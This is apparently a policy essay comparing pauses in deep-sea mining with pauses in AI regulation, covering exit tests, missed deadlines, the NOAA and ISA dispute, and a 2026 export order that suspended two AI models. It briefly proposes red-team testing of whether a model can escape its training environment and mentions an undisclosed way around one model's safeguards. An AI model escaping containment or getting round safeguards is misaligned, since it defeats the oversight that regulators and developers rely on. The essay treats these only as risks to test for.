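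Some in the industry also object that a country pausing alone would only fall behind. This objection depends partly on how companies respond when one regulator is stricter than another.

### The terms of a workable pause

Suppose a health ministry wants to pause the use of AI agents that schedule operations. It first needs a definition that an inspector can apply. "Advanced AI" would be too vague, but an inspector could check a hospital's own computers for "software that can change an operating-theatre booking without a person approving the change". Other kinds of AI are harder to define. Lorica, who is sceptical of broad AI rules, asks whether a law pausing AI systems that improve themselves would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to speed up model training. Without a clear answer, he doubts that anyone could say what the law prohibited.

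The ministry then exempts a limited amount of research. It might allow the agent in 20 hospitals that together make 1,000 bookings a day, and require researchers to register each trial's plan and publish its results, so that hospitals can't pass off ordinary use as research. The exemption has to be large enough to produce the evidence needed to end the pause. If that evidence requires 180,000 bookings, the 20 hospitals will need about six months to produce it.

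Developers could pay for the trials through a fund that the ministry spends, which would keep them from choosing the researchers. The money should be in place when the pause begins, because people who are content with the pause will have little reason to find it later.

The ministry also has to name who will decide whether the results pass. This could be a small panel of statisticians and clinicians who have no stake in the product and can see the raw logs, and the panel could publish its reasons. A political body might deadlock, as the ISA's Assembly has, and a developer could end the pause whenever it chose.

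The exit test needs to be stricter than the earlier trial, whose alarm at 15 double-bookings would miss an agent twice as bad as the staff about a fifth of the time. That is too often for a test that could allow an agent into every hospital in the country. The ministry could instead require no more than 25 double-bookings in 180,000, where the staff would make 18. An agent as good as the staff would then pass about 96 per cent of the time, and one twice as bad only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The ministry should also limit repeat attempts, because if five agents that bad each tried once, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that at least one passed.

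| Paused activity | Vague exit test | Measurable exit test |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Scientific knowledge is "sufficient" | Three years of published surveys at the mining and comparison sites, able to detect a one-third fall in animal numbers 80 per cent of the time, followed by a mining test whose damage stays within a limit set beforehand |
| AI agents that book operations | Agents are "safe" | No more than 25 double-bookings in 180,000, confirmed by the panel from raw logs |
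| Training larger AI models | Scientists reach "broad consensus" | Outside testers with full access spend 2,000 hours trying to get a model out of its training environment, and fail |
| Building AI data centres | Congress passes a law that ensures "safety and prosperity" | Regional grid operators certify enough spare power for each new centre, and its operator pays for the connection |

The vague data-centre test comes from a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until a later law expressly ended it. Congress could end the moratorium even without this clause, so the clause gives builders no condition to meet. The alternative in the table covers only electricity, so people who oppose data centres because of what AI might do would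 reject it.

The test for larger models has the same limitation. It covers one known danger, escape from containment, and reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or cause harm in a way nobody has thought of. Governments pausing frontier training would need tests for every danger they can name. They would also have to decide how much unknown risk to accept after a model passed them all, because requiring proof that no unknown danger remains would make the pause permanent.

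Finally, the ministry sets a review date and says what happens if nobody decides by then. The Arctic agreement continues by default, which suits irreversible harm. For scheduling agents, whose mistakes a hospital can usually correct, the pause could lapse after 18 months unless the ministry renews it with published reasons. That leaves a year for the trials and six months for the panel. If no trial has begun by the sixth month, the minister should have to tell parliament why, while there is still time to start one.

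## Handling deadlines and applicants who go to another regulator

Both pauses and ordinary applications need a rule for what happens if nobody decides by the review date. Seabed mining has had such a rule since 1994, and it favours the applicant. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) still missed its deadline, and the company that stood to gain most took its plans to the United States.

### The two-year rule

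Under the 1994 agreement on seabed mining, a state can ask the ISA's Council to finish the exploitation rules if a company from that state intends to apply to mine. The Council then has two years to do so. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work, based on the treaty and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

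Some deadline is reasonable because, without one, states that dislike mining could block it forever by never finishing the rules, after companies had paid for years of exploration.

Nauru made the request in June 2021 on behalf of NORI, and the two years ended on 9 July 2023. The Council had not finished the rules, but no company had applied, so the missed deadline had no automatic effect. The Council set a new target of July 2025 and missed that too. It also agreed that if an application arrived before the rules were ready, it would take up the meaning of the two-year rule as a priority at its next meeting.

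That meeting would be difficult, because lawyers disagree about most of the clause. Some read "shall" as applying to both verbs, so the Council has to approve. Others argue that a body that must "consider" an application must also be free to reject it, especially if the mine would breach the treaty's duty to protect the marine environment. The clause also leaves unclear whether it covers an application made after the deadline, and whether provisional approval would let a company start mining or only hold its place until the rules were adopted. A bank would be much less willing to finance a ship if approval only held the company's place.

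On separate grounds, the legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn conclude that the ISA can't lawfully approve any mine until it has rules for sharing the proceeds, as reported in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. The treaty requires these rules, the Assembly must approve them, and the ISA can't apply them provisionally. The ISA's Finance Committee produced a first draft framework only in 2024.

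The 1994 agreement has a second, less discussed default. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan of work and the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. A deadlock in the Council could therefore lead to a mine being approved.

The two-year deadline is also unrelated to how long it takes to gather the evidence. The ISA advises contractors to survey for at least three years before a mining test, so a company that began on the day of Nauru's request would still have been surveying when the deadline passed.

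### The Metals Company and NOAA

In March 2025 NORI's parent, The Metals Company, announced that its subsidiary TMC USA would apply to mine under American law. A month later President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed permits, and the company filed for a commercial permit. The company applied for two exploration licences in July 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

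The law is the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) administers. Congress meant it to apply only until a treaty replaced it, but the United States never joined the treaty and the act stayed in force.

Under NOAA's old procedure, a company first obtained an exploration licence and later applied for a permit to mine. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for both together. The Metals Company filed a combined application and announced in August that NOAA had published it (*NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). This shortcut is defensible for a company that has already explored, and The Metals Company's subsidiaries have surveyed the area for years under ISA contracts. But if NOAA let a company with few surveys use it, the agency would be deciding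 whether to permit mining before exploration had revealed much.

In September 2026 NOAA also certified an exploration application from the company, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September. They say NOAA withheld every relevant document from public review, including studies of the effects of the proposed work. Outsiders can't point out weaknesses in a baseline they haven't seen. NOAA could still release the studies before it decides whether to grant a licence, but outsiders would have little time to review them. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on both the licence and the mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA does not appear to have announced one by 5 December.

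The company has a fair complaint. The ISA has been writing exploitation rules since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines, including one that the treaty imposed. Meanwhile, the company has paid for surveys and for the best test yet of a modern mining machine. Its supporters also argue that seabed mining would do less damage than mining on land.

The US government argues that the ISA's monopoly doesn't bind countries outside the treaty, and that the US needs metals from sources its rivals don't control. Its delegate said at the ISA in July that American rules set strong environmental and transparency standards, with 60 days for public comment and a hearing, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The 1980 act does contain a serious test, since it bars NOAA from issuing a permit if the agency can reasonably expect a significant adverse effect on the environment. NOAA's application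 of that test will matter more than the speed of its work.

ISA members reply that the international seabed belongs to all humankind, so no country can license mining there on its own. The ISA's Secretary-General has called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. No court has ruled on whether that prohibition binds the United States.

### How the ISA responded

In July 2025 the ISA began an inquiry into whether contractors were helping to bypass it. In January 2026 the Secretary-General asked 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. None reported anything, and two added that they thought the request was unlawful. This was the likely result, because the inquiry depended on companies reporting themselves.

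The inquiry was still open when the Council extended NORI's exploration contract in July 2026. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA found NORI had met all the renewal criteria. NORI therefore keeps exclusive ISA rights for five more years and can still apply to the ISA for permission to mine, while TMC USA asks NOAA for permission to mine many of the same areas.

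It would have been unfair to punish NORI before the inquiry had found anything, and NORI and TMC USA are legally separate companies. But the arrangement lets the group bypass the ISA with almost no penalty. If the American application fails, the group still has its place in the ISA's queue. Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's record of compliance to count when the ISA extends contracts. A clearer solution would be a contract term that ends the holder's rights if it, its parent or a sister company seeks permission elsewhere to mine the same area, so that a company would know the consequence before it signed.

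Greenpeace complained to the Council that TMC USA had used data collected under ISA contracts in its American application. The ISA would be wrong to withhold the data, because NOAA might then decide on less evidence. Although it is galling for the ISA to have organised the research for a rival regulator's decision, it would do better to enforce its own rule that environmental data be public, so that everyone can check what NOAA was told.

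The ISA has no ships to stop a miner, so its leverage comes through its members. Greenpeace (2026) notes that Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company, has agreed to supply TMC USA's mining technology. Korea Zinc, which invested $85.2 million in The Metals Company in 2025, could refine its metals. Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Korea all belong to the ISA and could restrict what their companies do. At the July meetings, a coalition of campaign groups suggested a blacklist of companies involved in illegal mining. But ISA members couldn't agree even to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for its opinion on mining outside the treaty.

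### When a higher authority overrides a stricter one

The lease sale off American Samoa involved no change of regulator. The federal government went ahead in federal waters despite the territory's moratorium and the court ruling against the fisheries agency. Earthjustice's *Court Rules Trump Administration Violated Law in Greenlighting American Samoa Deep-Sea Mining* (2026) quotes the judge, who described the agency's review as "cramped, expedited, informal" and apparently unprecedented for offshore leasing.

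The opponents sued on 18 August and won only three days before the auction. Their lawyers now want the leases voided, but the judge had not ordered the government to stop, and officials could argue that the leases allow only surveys until further reviews are done. *American Samoa deep-sea mining lease sale goes ahead* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026) reports that both areas sold for the minimum bid, with royalties of 2 per cent for the first five years of production and 5 per cent after that. By 1 December a federal judge had found a similar violation in the review for a lease sale off the Northern Marianas, according to *Judge rules Marianas seabed mining lease assessment violates Endangered Species Act* (Samoa News, 2026). A law that requires an assessment should bar the next step while the assessment is void. Otherwise the step can go ahead even after opponents win in court.

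American states that regulate AI are in a position like American Samoa's. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules conflicted with his policy. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, notes that the order made exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and states' own purchasing. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

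A single national rule has advantages because a model's harms cross state borders and companies would otherwise have to satisfy many different rulebooks. But Congress could override the state laws before replacing them. State incident reports are among the few records that could become a baseline, so a federal law that ended them without collecting the same information would leave every regulator knowing less.

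### An export order against two AI models

In June 2026 the US government had no statutory procedure for withdrawing a dangerous AI model, so it used export law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that a directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

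Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the controls took the legal form of a letter telling the company it needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from this requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

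Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique found a few simple software flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the order prevented little harm, because anyone with bad intentions could have switched to one of those models. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and outsiders can't check it against the government's evidence.

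Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other department had to review a letter of this kind. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it also removes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown points out that Kessler's bureau had treated remote access to software as outside export controls in three published opinions, and that a bill pending in Congress would give it the missing power to control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

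The government took a globally used model offline within hours, faster than any seabed regulator could shut down a mine. But it restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a user is, and it published no test that the models had to pass to return. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 18 days without them made anyone safer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that without broader AI rules, the department may be able to issue only private, one-off orders.

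Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary framework for sharing models before release. The threat may well make them cooperate, but without knowing what would get a release blocked, they can't collect the right evidence in advance. Emergency orders would work better if they expired after a few weeks and officials told the company in writing why the order was issued and what would end it. Officials could publish the evidence once the flaw was fixed.

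### What should happen when time runs out

AI regulators will miss deadlines as well. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator's silence for 30 days can already count as approval for a real-world test. The American framework lets developers give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release, and a company that has waited 30 days may reasonably feel free to release the model.

Suppose an office receives 15 applications a month and has the staff to review ten. If a missed deadline counts as approval, about a third of the systems will eventually reach the public without review, and applicants benefit from sending long files and answering questions slowly. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the office turns away a third of the applicants without review, and an official who dislikes a product can block it by ignoring the application.

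Deadlines can distort decisions even when missing one has no automatic effect. The FDA has target dates for reviewing new drugs, but missing one doesn't automatically approve the drug. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before the target date were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis, but the result is plausible because officials close to a deadline have a reason to stop asking questions.

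For irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, refusal is the safer default. The applicant should then be able to take the case to an independent reviewer, who would decide on the same evidence. In England, for example, a developer can appeal to a national inspectorate if a council misses its deadline for deciding on a building project. The clock should start only when the baseline is complete, and pause while the regulator waits for data from the applicant.

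A milder default makes sense when a hospital can correct the mistakes. If the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on the scheduling agent, the developer could be allowed to run it in one hospital, with the usual logs and stopping rule. The company could then start using the agent during the delay, without an unreviewed system going into every hospital in the country.

### When refusal only moves the harm

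A strict regulator can meet every deadline and still achieve little if the activity moves elsewhere. Let s be the share of the refused use that moves to another system, and let k be the harm per use there, compared with the refused system. The fraction of the harm that remains is then:

s × k

Refusal lowers total harm if this value is less than 1. The invented figures below show how much the answer can vary.

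| Refused system | Share that moves (s) | Relative harm per use (k) | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that schedules operations | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Chatbot that gives medical advice | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Model that helps criminals break into computers, when an unmonitored rival is available | 90% | 1.5 | 135% |

Few hospitals would install an unlawful agent, because they answer to inspectors and insurers and have a reputation to lose. Refusal therefore works well for hospitals, even if the unlawful agents are worse than the one refused. A criminal has none of these reasons to obey and may move to a model that nobody monitors. In the last row, refusing the monitored model makes things worse.

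The same reasoning applies to seabed mining. If every company the ISA turned away could mine under American law with equally damaging methods, the ISA's strictness wouldn't protect the seabed. It would protect some of it if some of those companies couldn't find a shipowner, refiner or lender willing to work outside the treaty. If NOAA were as strict as the ISA, switching regulators would do no environmental harm, though it would still weaken the treaty.

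Timing matters more for AI because an open-weight model may soon match the closed one that a regulator refused. Suppose a regulator holds back a closed model for a year because it could help attackers, and a downloadable model with the same ability appears after three months. The delay then protects people from that ability for three months, and for the other nine it mostly burdens lawful users.

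Three months can still be valuable if software companies use the time to repair flaws. The gap may be longer or shorter, depending on the danger. It might also grow if regulators held closed models back, because some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones. But a regulator that wants a year's delay should plan for the possibility that other developers will catch up after about three months.

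### Making it harder to go elsewhere

One remedy is mutual recognition. The 1980 seabed act lets the United States recognise licences from countries with compatible rules, and in 1984 the United States and seven other countries agreed not to license overlapping areas. All seven later joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, leaving the United States without partners. For AI, mutual recognition would spare a developer from repeating the same tests in ten countries. But if every country had to accept the others' permits, developers would apply to the most lenient one. Regulators can more safely accept each other's test results and baseline data while making their own permit decisions, because hospitals in one country may have safeguards that those in another lack.

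A regulator can also control sales in its own territory, wherever the developer is based. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around blocks rose. Italy's order changed the company's behaviour, even though it couldn't stop determined individuals from using ChatGPT.

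This leverage is much weaker against open-weight models. When Italy blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, anyone could still download DeepSeek's published model and run it. A regulator can still ban hospitals and banks from using such a model, and this is worth doing because many ordinary mistakes would happen there. For seabed metals, the best place for a market rule is the refinery, because inspectors can easily recognise a nodule, but after refining its nickel looks like any other nickel.

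Controls on computing hardware apply before a model exists. Training the largest models takes many thousands of advanced chips, and few companies make them. These controls can slow a developer that moves abroad, but developers can get around them. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A developer that can't buy chips may also be able to rent them over the internet. Hardware controls do little once someone has published a model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. They are best suited to a pause on very large training runs, and are nearly useless for preventing a hospital from using an AI agent.

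Penalties deter companies that have something to lose. If a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model without a permit and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $250 million to make the release unprofitable on average. A company with no assets in the country can ignore a fine, but a ban of several years on selling there may still deter it. The ban should also cover its parent and sister companies, so that the company can't apply again under another name. Only companies that go ahead without a permit they need should be banned. A developer that gets a lawful permit abroad and stays out of the stricter country's market has not cheated anyone. If the stricter country objects, it would have to persuade the other government to change its rules.
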